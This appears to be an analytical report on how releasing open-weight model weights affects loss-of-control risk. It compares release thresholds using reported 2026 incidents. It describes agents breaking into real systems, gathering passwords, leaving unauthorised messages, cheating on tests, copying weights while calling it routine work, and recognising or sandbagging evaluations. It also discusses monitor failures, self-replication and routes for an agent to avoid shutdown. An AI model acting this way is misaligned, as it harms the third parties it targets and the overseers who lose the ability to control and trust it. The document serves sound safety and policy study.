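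The design also leaves out most of what changes when weights are published. Every model ran as its developer had supplied it, in the same environment and under the same monitor, whereas a downloaded model may be modified and run without monitoring. A model that isn't monitored needs no skill at evasion. Setting the evasion factor to 1 for that case raises the product for a model with 0.55 on every factor from 0.17 to 0.30.

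Some of the cases also nearly ordered the model to misbehave. In one, the agent had standing instructions to hide a copy of a piece of malware before deleting the original. A model that fails that case is partly following instructions, so the failure rates probably overstate how often the models would misbehave unprompted.

### Monitoring and shutdown

A company that runs a closed model can watch how it behaves and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

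This had mixed results in the 2026 incidents, when agents broke into other people's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people in charge of the security response did not learn how significant it was. A security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, led OpenAI to discover the break-ins, and it then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

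Anthropic took even longer to find one of its own cases. In July, it searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during tests. It did not find a fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Developers of closed models can be slow to notice a problem, but they can act quickly once they do, and they have usage records to search. When a company runs a downloaded model, such records exist only if the company keeps them, and the developer has no right to see them.

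The best reply is that whoever runs a downloaded model can monitor it too. A bank can watch its own agents and switch them off. Developers can also publish monitoring tools alongside the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, discusses such tools in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Users can easily disable these tools, but they still help to prevent accidental harm. They are likely to help more with loss of control than with misuse, because a criminal will remove a filter that gets in the way, but a bank has good reason to keep a tool that stops its agent from attacking other companies.

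Some operators will not bother to monitor their agents, and even a modest drop in vigilance can let many more dangerous actions continue. Suppose agents start doing something dangerous 100 times a year. If their operators catch 95 of these cases, 5 continue. If they catch 80, 20 continue, which is four times as many. The quality of the monitoring also matters. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the 2026 incidents, those that could block actions as they happened worked reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because it wrongly classified the targets as simulated based on the model's reasoning. A small company running a downloaded agent is unlikely to have a better monitor.

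### Further training

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its safety training (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). The models they used are long out of date, but newer ones have the same basic weakness.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software that measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when it loses its safeguards. The software includes training data for simulating both deliberate and accidental removal. The team tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. To remove the safeguards deliberately, the team trained models on just 51 harmful examples or edited the weights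 directly, which needs no training.

The alterations hardly changed the models' knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated danger by multiplying a model's accuracy on questions related to biological weapons by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. A model with 85% accuracy scores 0.04 if it complies with 5% of those requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95%. The gap in scores between the original and altered versions grew with model size, because larger models contain more knowledge.

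All of this evidence is about misuse, and training that weakens refusals may not make a model more likely to resist shutdown. Huang and colleagues have evidence more relevant to loss of control. They fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 1,000 examples for each of its three worst motives: self-preservation, favouring AI and excessive eagerness to please. Its failure rate in the 400 cases fell from 32% to 25%, with little effect on its general abilities.

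A fairly small amount of fine-tuning can therefore change the relevant tendencies, and in this experiment it improved them. People who download a model can make it safer or more dangerous, but most are trying to do neither. It would be more useful, then, to know how a model behaves in these cases after someone has trained it to write medical notes or answer customers.

Closed models are also vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers ran several of the experiments on these attacks through companies' own customisation services. But a company can withdraw a customised model that turns out badly, whereas thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are in circulation.

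Developers of open-weight models also lack a good defence against this, because tamper-resistant training is easy to undo. The effects of filtering the training data last longer, but Casper and colleagues find that filtering does not durably shape tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

### Someone sets a system free

In 2023, an anonymous user gave AutoGPT, an early AI agent program, the goal of destroying humanity and publicised the results under the name ChaosGPT. The agent searched the web and posted on social media but achieved nothing. At least one person was therefore willing to try this, if only as a stunt, and did not need open weights to do it, since ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's closed models.

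Releasing a model's weights would mainly affect whether the developer can stop an agent that runs on it. An agent that runs on a closed model depends on the developer's servers for every step of its reasoning, so the developer can stop it by closing one account. The developer can't do this if the agent runs on downloaded weights, because it then needs only a computer and electricity.

Releasing weights also increases the number of people who could set an agent loose without anyone checking them. Suppose a million people can run a capable model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of setting an agent loose. The chance that at least one does so is 63%. If a company offered the same model as a closed service and stopped 99% of such attempts, the chance would be 1%.

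The number of people who would try to set an agent free is unknown. The thousands of models with disabled safeguards are weak evidence that many would, because someone who wants a chatbot that swears or writes pornography may not want it to run unsupervised. A freed agent would also have to pay for its computing power to keep running, which current agents may not be able to do for long. Deliberate release seems the most convincing of the ways in which publishing weights might add to the risk, because it requires no flaw in the model and leaves the developer with no way to respond.

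### Weights that are already public

An agent can keep running on a closed model against the developer's wishes only if someone or something gets the weights out of the company. This is an obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than people used to think. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in July, and the company has since tightened access to model weights. An agent based on an open-weight model can download its own weights from a public website, and nobody would notice one more download.

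The usual reply is that weights are useless without hardware. The AI research newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. An agent running on a model that large could not hide on home computers. It would have to rent or break into a data centre, where the owner might notice. Smaller models fit on much cheaper machines but are less capable.

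The reply is weaker if a system can replace itself with a smaller one. An agent running on a closed model could, in principle, download an open-weight model and leave it to continue the work. Huang and colleagues tested similar behavior. In one of their cases, an agent without internet access learns that another machine holds a powerful model with no safety training, and it fails the test if it secretly fetches the weights. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 copied a model's weights and prepared to train the copy on harmful data, while presenting this as routine work. Public weights could therefore make closed systems harder to contain too. Whether that counts against a particular release depends on what people could already download, since one more model of the same quality would give the agent very little.

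### Copies that nobody updates

Developers seem able to reduce dangerous tendencies from one version to the next. Anthropic recreated the most serious of its four incidents as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer can move every user of a closed model to the safer version, but if Mythos 5 had been open-weight, anyone who had kept a copy could still use it.

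Developers may also discover such a flaw only after release. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave this badly, because the company had never tested it on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

But people often replace old models because new ones are better. AISI recommends that a developer who has published a harmful model stop offering downloads and release a safer replacement, which makes the old model obsolete sooner. If half of the remaining users switched every six months, 100,000 running copies would fall to about 6,000 in two years. Those copies would also face better defences by then. Persistent flaws are therefore most dangerous in the first months after a release, or if the replacement is no better at the work people want done.

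### The risk inside AI companies

The strongest counterargument is that loss of control is most likely to begin inside AI companies, which run their most capable closed models with wide permissions before anyone else has access to them. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident outside the companies. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, including an attempt to deceive a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. AISI found no resulting harm. It stopped every run within about an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days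 earlier.

The main open-weight case was milder. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the security company Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills when the model found that it could reach the internet, downloaded the answers from GitHub and used them. The table compares this case with the other incidents.

| Who was testing | Model | What it did | Conditions |
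|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly an internal closed model | Entered parts of OpenAI's and other organisations' systems | Reduced safeguards; agents got around the network restrictions |
| Anthropic, in four incidents | Four closed models | Entered real organisations' systems | Told there was no internet access, but a mistake had left it on |
| Meta's outside tester | Closed (Muse Spark 1.1) | Altered another company's systems | Internet access left on by mistake |
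| AISI | Two closed models (mainly Claude Mythos 5) | Targeted real people and a software project | Internet access on and filters off, both deliberately |
| Frontier Security | Open-weight (Kimi K3) | Cheated by downloading the answers | Internet access left on by mistake |

These incidents are good evidence that capable models, given a difficult task, sometimes take harmful steps that nobody asked for. They do not show that the models were trying to escape human control. Anthropic found that its models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Some of OpenAI's agents went further; they stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and passwords for the group. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot estimate how common such behaviour is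 elsewhere.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about openness. OpenAI and AISI discovered theirs through security alerts, and Anthropic found its own by searching its records, but nobody can monitor or search every downloaded copy of a model in the same way. If downloaded agents had done similar things on private machines, fewer people would know. The tests also differed. OpenAI's agents were working on many tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and they kept looking for new approaches. Kimi K3 found the answers online, so it had no reason to break into anything.

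Experts also disagree about whether to blame the model or Frontier Security's test setup in the Kimi case, according to Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026). Frontier Security argues that the case is more worrying than it looks, because the American models were either unreleased or had reduced safeguards for the test, while anyone can already run Kimi K3. That is a reason to expect more trouble from open copies, but one model taking a shortcut does not establish it, and closed models take shortcuts too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested on its hacking evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

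Even if most of the risk comes from models used inside companies, publishing the weights could still add to the total risk. A developer trains and tests a model internally whether or not it later publishes the weights, so the marginal risk of publication does not include the risk from internal use. Suppose internal use carries 5 units of expected harm, and the model then adds 1 unit as a closed service or 2 units with open weights. The total is 6 or 7, so publishing adds 1 unit. It would still add 1 if internal use carried only half a unit. High risk inside companies is a good reason to regulate internal use, but it does not show that publication is harmless.

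The lead that closed models have still matters because it gives everyone else time to prepare, though that time may be short. Import AI judged in July that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes the model behind the Hugging Face break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects open models to soon be as capable as the models in that incident.

Open weights also helped with the response to that incident. Axios reports that Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards got in the way, so it used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Open weights benefit research on model safety too. An estimate of how releasing weights affects the risk of loss of control should subtract such benefits from the added risk.

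### Responding once copies are public

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what governments and companies could do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. The first step, *containment*, stops the system from spreading by cutting off what it needs to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The second, *threat neutralisation*, removes the danger before people restore those services, because otherwise the system could start again.

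The measures become more drastic as incidents become more severe. In the mildest class, responders isolate particular machines and increase monitoring. In the next, they shut down parts of the network and deny the system computing power, with international coordination. In the worst, they might switch off power grids and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents in which no system is resisting, such as when many agents interact too fast for people to follow.

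Open weights leave most of this toolkit in place but remove the cheapest tool.

| Measure | Agent running on a closed model | Agent running on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer switches the model off | Stops it, unless the weights have leaked | Not possible |
| Cloud company closes the account | Cuts off the agent's software and tools | Stops copies on rented servers, but not on private machines |
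| Hosting site removes the weights | Not needed | Slows new copies, but leaves existing ones |
| Developer issues a safer version | Replaces the old one for everyone | Helps only where people install it |
| Authorities cut networks or power | Works, at great cost | Works, at the same great cost |

MacCarthy is right that governments can still reach hosting sites and cloud companies after a release. For a very large model, that may be enough, since few people own the hardware to run it privately. For a smaller one, responders might have to turn to network shutdowns sooner than they would with a closed model. In that case, releasing the weights could turn a manageable incident into loss of control, even if it did not make the agent more likely to misbehave.

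Releasing weights also changes threat neutralisation. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on many devices that restart when containment ends. With an open-weight model, thousands of people already have copies of the original weights, and nobody could delete them all. But a stored file does nothing until someone runs it, and most of those people would run it for ordinary purposes. Responders would need to find what made the dangerous agent different, such as its instructions, stored notes, accounts or modified weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing where a model came from as a priority for dealing with misuse, and these tools would help here too. If the original model was dangerous without modification, tracing would not be enough, because any copy could cause the same problem again.

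### A study that could settle the question

A controlled experiment could measure most of these effects separately. Researchers would start with one capable open-weight model and run it as an agent on long, ordinary tasks in a sealed imitation of the internet, with simulated cloud companies, websites and businesses. Unlike some of Huang and colleagues' cases, the instructions would never tell the agent to do anything harmful. The researchers would compare four groups:

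| | Version the developer published | Versions that downloaders have fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring like a closed developer's | Group A | Group B |
| Monitoring like a typical downloader's | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with B would show how further training changes the agent's behaviour, and comparing A with C would show the effect of losing the developer's monitoring. Researchers would have to choose the fine-tuned versions at random from those that people use, because picking the worst ones would exaggerate the effect. They would also need to survey companies to learn how a typical downloader monitors its agents.

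When an agent did something dangerous, the researchers would try to shut it down and record how long that took. The agent could download its own weights again from a simulated public website in only half of the runs. Comparing the two halves would show how much access to public weights helps a system survive. Repeating the experiment with an older version of the model would show how much harm comes from copies that nobody updates.

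The experiment would have to be large, since dangerous behaviour is probably rare in ordinary work. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs in each group to reliably tell a rate of 1% from 2%, and about 23,500 to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. AISI or a large developer could probably afford this for hour-long tasks, but it would be very expensive for tasks that take days.

This kind of experiment could not show how many people would set an agent free on purpose. Researchers could measure how long such an agent kept running, and cloud companies could report how often they find one. If the fine-tuned and poorly monitored agents did no worse than the others, Concordia AI and Z.AI could cite that result instead of the current lack of evidence. If those agents did worse, the size of the difference would help assessors decide how much lower the limit on autonomy should be for open-weight models.

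## What each threshold would decide about a current open-weight model

Developers are releasing open-weight models without waiting for such an experiment. On 24 October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Anyone can now download them from Hugging Face, where the page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The model is among the strongest with open weights, so it is a good case for comparing the outcomes of different release rules.

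### The rules side by side

Moonshot's own release rule covers only cyber misuse. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The rule therefore allows an open-weight model to be good at hacking as long as closed models are better. That same month, China's government proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws.

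The table compares Moonshot's rule with five others. OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss also focused on misuse, but it relied mainly on a fixed level of danger.

| Rule | What assessors measure | Where the bar lies | What follows above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, 2026 (misuse only) | Hacking ability compared with closed models | The level of the best closed models | The developer reduces the ability or keeps the weights private |
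| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, 2025 (mainly misuse) | Biology and hacking after malicious fine-tuning | "High" capability, such as meaningful help for novices in creating biological threats | No release without adequate safeguards |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Misuse and accidents, weighed against society's defences | Yellow and red lines, with an extra margin for open weights | Yellow: limited or staged release. Red: suspension |
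| Seger and colleagues | Help with catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Either one is enough to cause concern | Rigorous tests, alternatives to publication, and sometimes no release |
| Greenblatt | Effect on AI research, and autonomous replication | AI developers' algorithms improve about 1.5 times faster, or the model replicates and adapts to obstacles | Release is probably harmful |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control | Levels that the developer sets, plus a safety margin | The developer withholds or restricts the model, or adds safeguards, and assesses it again |

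Moonshot's threshold rises whenever a company releases a stronger closed model. Suppose a company sells access to a model that could shut down a power grid, and relies on monitoring to stop customers from trying. Moonshot's rule would let another developer publish a slightly weaker model soon afterwards, and nobody would monitor the copies. The closed model's release would not change a fixed threshold like OpenAI's.

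### What the tests show

Moonshot found that its model got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

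Removing security tasks from the training doubled the failure rate but would not delay an attacker for long. If every attempt on every task had the same chance of success, an 81.0% success rate within three attempts would mean about 42% per attempt, and the released version would reach 90.5% after four or five attempts. A downloader with enough resources could also put security tasks back into the training. For rules that cover modified copies, the relevant score is therefore at least 90.5%.

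UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested the previous model, Kimi K3. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, which the best closed models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

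The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at writing exploits, but Moonshot's test is too different from ExploitBench to show how K3.1 Pro would score on ExploitBench.

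Maier mentions no biology test in the launch material. The closest substitute is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the best-documented open-weight model of 2026. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The model scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while three leading closed models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. This suggests broad scientific knowledge, but not that the model could guide an amateur through laboratory work.

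A fuller biology assessment need not take long. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers received several versions of OpenAI's closed model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Moonshot allowed 11 days between launching its service and its deadline for publishing the weights. The versions SecureBio tested included one without biological safeguards, which is the most relevant version for an open release.

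The evidence on autonomy is indirect. Moonshot's Kimi launch post reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computing tasks, just behind the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. In one project, it improved the controls of a simulated human body over 167 rounds. The body had been collapsing within seconds, and by the end it could walk for 11.2 seconds.

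These results show that K3.1 Pro can keep working towards a well-defined goal, but not whether it could pay for a server or survive an attempt to shut it down. Public coding tests may also overstate what open-weight models can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a public software test, compared with 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The gap was wider on a private test, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

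Maier mentions no test of autonomous replication or of the model's effect on AI research, and the two government assessments of K3 and GLM-5.2 include neither. There is therefore almost no evidence for applying the rules that count loss of control.

### Where the rules agree and part

The next table shows the result of applying each rule to K3.1 Pro, first on the present evidence and then as if a good replication test had given a clear answer. The last row assumes that Moonshot followed the EU code.

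| Rule | On present evidence | If the model could replicate | If it clearly could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | Wait: strong at hacking, and no biology result | Wait, for the same reasons | Wait, for the same reasons |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Probably yellow: staged release | Probably red: suspend | Probably yellow |
| Seger and colleagues | Wait for tests | Withhold, at least at first | Wait for misuse tests |
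| Greenblatt | Unclear, because nobody has reported a replication test | Withhold | Probably publish |
| EU code of practice | Wait for a full assessment | Withhold if the model crosses the developer's own limit | Depends on the other three risks |

On present evidence, the thresholds differ mainly in how they handle missing results. Moonshot's rule does not cover biology or autonomy, so missing results in those areas do not affect its decision. The EU code requires developers to assess loss of control, so a developer cannot finish the assessment without some evidence about it. Two developers could agree on exactly how much autonomy is dangerous and still make opposite decisions about K3.1 Pro because they handle missing results differently.

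Moonshot and OpenAI would also disagree about hacking, though neither would need to consider loss of control to decide. Moonshot considers whether closed models are better, while OpenAI would consider whether K3.1 Pro is dangerous in absolute terms. A model that can exploit most of a set of recent flaws might be. An assessor who wants a stricter threshold could therefore set a fixed one for misuse, without adding loss of control.

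If tests clearly showed that K3.1 Pro could replicate, all four rules that cover autonomy would probably stop the release, while Moonshot's and OpenAI's decisions would stay the same. If tests clearly showed that it could not, Greenblatt, unlike most of the others, would probably favour release even if the model turned out to be dangerous in biology.

K3.1 Pro almost certainly meets the bar that Seger and colleagues took from Anthropic's 2023 scale, "low level autonomous capabilities", since K3 once completed an attack that would take an expert 20 hours. So do the other leading open-weight models. The bar can still show which models need thorough testing, but no longer which are safe to publish.

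### Testing for autonomous replication

Researchers have tested replication for several years, in two main ways. One is to tell a model to copy itself and see whether it succeeds. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University did this in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), giving two open-weight models software tools and access to the machine they were running on. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 9 of 10.

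Both models are now old and weak, so a current model could probably do the task easily. But copying files on a machine it already has permission to use is a small part of keeping itself running in the world. The models did not have to get money, rent a server or avoid anyone trying to stop them.

The other way is to divide replication into parts and test each one. AISI did this in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), with 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of a company, installing them on new machines, and staying there for a long time. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, or in 9 if only the hardest versions counted. It could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that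 would last. By December 2025, AISI reported that the best models succeeded on about 60% of its replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023.

A model with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt has a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once if it is allowed ten. If it had to complete four such steps in a row with only one attempt at each, its chance would be about 1 in 40,000. Many real-world failures would be harmless and allow another attempt, but some would alert a bank or a cloud company. A score on separate parts therefore gives little idea of how close a model is to completing the whole task.

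Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk report placed most models in the green zone for self-replication and some reasoning models in the yellow zone. None crossed the red line. A later edition added a scenario with limited resources. Zones are easier to use in a release decision than a list of scores, but they depend just as much on what the test required.

An open-weight model needs a somewhat different test. Since it can download its own weights, evaluators should treat the step of getting them out of a company as already passed. Installing them may be harder, because K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters as the Fudan models, which had about 70 billion, and needs a large cluster of expensive chips. If evaluators had it copy a small model instead, they would overestimate its ability to copy itself.

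Greenblatt's condition that the model can adapt to obstacles is vague, but evaluators could measure it the way epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease. They would run copies of the model in a simulated internet, remove them at a realistic rate, and count how many new copies each one started before its removal. If each copy lasted 10 days and started a new one every 20 days, it would start 0.5 new copies on average, so 100 copies would become 50, then 25, and eventually none. If the copies learned to hide and lasted 30 days, each would start 1.5 new copies on average and their number would grow.

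This gives a natural threshold of one successor per copy. It also includes society's defences, which Concordia AI and Z.AI want to count, because better detection by cloud companies would lower the number of successors per copy. A realistic removal rate is hard to choose because nobody has had to hunt for large numbers of self-supporting agents. The threshold would therefore depend on a guess about defenders, which could make it wrong by a wide margin.

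### Measuring the speed of AI research

Greenblatt's other threshold is more precise but probably harder to test, because it concerns a whole industry's progress. The best figures come from companies that study their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

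How much a 46% success rate would speed up research depends on how much of researchers' time these tasks take up. Suppose they take up half, and the tasks that agents complete require no time from researchers. Agents would then save 23% of researchers' total time, and research would go 1.3 times as fast. For research to go 1.5 times as fast, the tasks would have to take up nearly three quarters of researchers' time. Checking the agents' work and waiting for experiments to finish would reduce the speedup.

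Google DeepMind's experience supports this caution. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of model capabilities kept rising at a steady rate, and the company attributed one unusually good model to more computing power and organisational investment.

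The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI counted completed tasks, while Google DeepMind looked at the resulting progress. Greenblatt's threshold concerns progress, so Google DeepMind's measure suits it better. But that measure can be slow to show changes, and companies may interpret it differently from month to month. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

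Neither company's figures are about K3.1 Pro, but they make it unlikely to cross this threshold. If stronger closed models had not clearly made Google DeepMind faster by October, a weaker open one would hardly make the leading companies 1.5 times faster. Those companies already have better models, so releasing K3.1 Pro adds little to their speed. It could help smaller groups more, especially those that want to modify a model. But the threshold may become relevant soon, since OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months.

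### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-designed test can give a falsely reassuring result if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model would resist shutdown. Their test catches 90% of models that would, and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it would resist falls from 20% to about 2%.

If dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 30% of them, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 15%. Repeating the test helps very little if the model recognises it every time. A failure is still informative, because there is no obvious reason for a model to behave worse in a test it recognises, though it may respond as if the situation were a game.

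A model may also deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Evaluators can partly correct for this by fine-tuning the model to do its best, which is another reason to test altered versions. Tests of tendencies are harder to fix, because a model trained to misbehave would no longer show what it does by itself. One advantage of open-weight models is that anyone can examine their internal activity for signs that they recognise a test.

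*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit, examined K3's awareness of being tested, among other subjects. It compared K3 on Moonshot's service, with extended reasoning and an active filter, with the published weights run on another company's computers without either. This is a useful check on what downloaders get, but a difference between the versions could come from the reasoning or the filter, since both changed at once.

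A model's ability to recognise tests affects some release rules more than others. It would make Moonshot's comparison of hacking scores less reliable only if the model hid its skill. The EU code requires a developer to have reassuring evidence about loss of control, and a pass that lowers the estimate only from 20% to 15% provides little. A rule that requires proof of safety could therefore become harder to meet as models got better at recognising tests, even if they were no more dangerous.

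### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the rules depend in some way on what other models can do. The table gives several estimates of how long open-weight models take to match earlier closed models.

| Ability | Source | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
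| Hacking | AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimated four-month lag in *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, corresponds to 8 points on its index of general capability. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so even a short lag can be a noticeable difference in ability. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of one closed US model. On a separate index, K3.1 Pro remained 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

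The lag in hacking is longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on short tasks, but only those from nearly seven months earlier in long attacks on simulated networks. The long attacks are more relevant to loss of control because they require a model to plan and keep going without help. But AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it had fewer long attacks and could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or persistence.

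For misuse, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But the fixes defenders publish can also help attackers, which reduces this benefit. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

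The harm a developer would prevent by withholding a model depends on how soon someone else would publish one as good, which the lag also does not show. Between mid-June and early November 2026, Z.AI and Moonshot released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about one strong model every seven weeks. If open weights at a new level of capability added 12 cyberattacks a year, withholding a model would prevent 2 attacks if a rival published an equal one two months later, and 6 if no rival did so for six months.

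### The baseline for loss of control

Closed models belong in the baseline for misuse because criminals can sometimes get help from them. They are a much worse comparison for loss of control, because a developer can usually switch off an agent that runs on its own service. Weights that people can already download are the better comparison for that risk.

Suppose the best closed model scores 85 for autonomy, K3.1 Pro scores 75 and the best earlier open-weight model scores 68. K3.1 Pro adds no new ability compared with the closed model, but it scores 7 points higher than the earlier open-weight one. If an agent becomes very hard to stop at a score of 70, releasing K3.1 Pro would put that ability beyond any developer's control for the first time, yet Moonshot's rule, applied to autonomy, would allow the release.

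The lag in open-weight models helps with loss of control by giving people a warning. OpenAI's agents broke into other systems by July 2026. If open-weight models reached the same general level three or four months later, the warning period ended in October or November. If the relevant measure is hacking skill, where the lag is six to seven months, the period would end in January or February 2027. Both dates could be too early, because the lag estimates count from public releases and the main model in the incident was internal.

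The choice of baseline also affects how much testing a model gets. Concordia AI and Z.AI want evaluation to be proportionate, and their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets out three levels based on how a model compares with the best closed ones:

- A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- A model that equals them gets standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
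- A model well below them gets simplified tests, and the community and industry largely govern themselves.

This is a sensible way to allocate a limited budget for assessing misuse. K3.1 Pro would probably belong at the second level, since it approaches the best closed models on some tasks and trails them on others. For loss of control, the same principle would put it at the first level, because it is the most capable, or close to it, of the models that nobody can withdraw.

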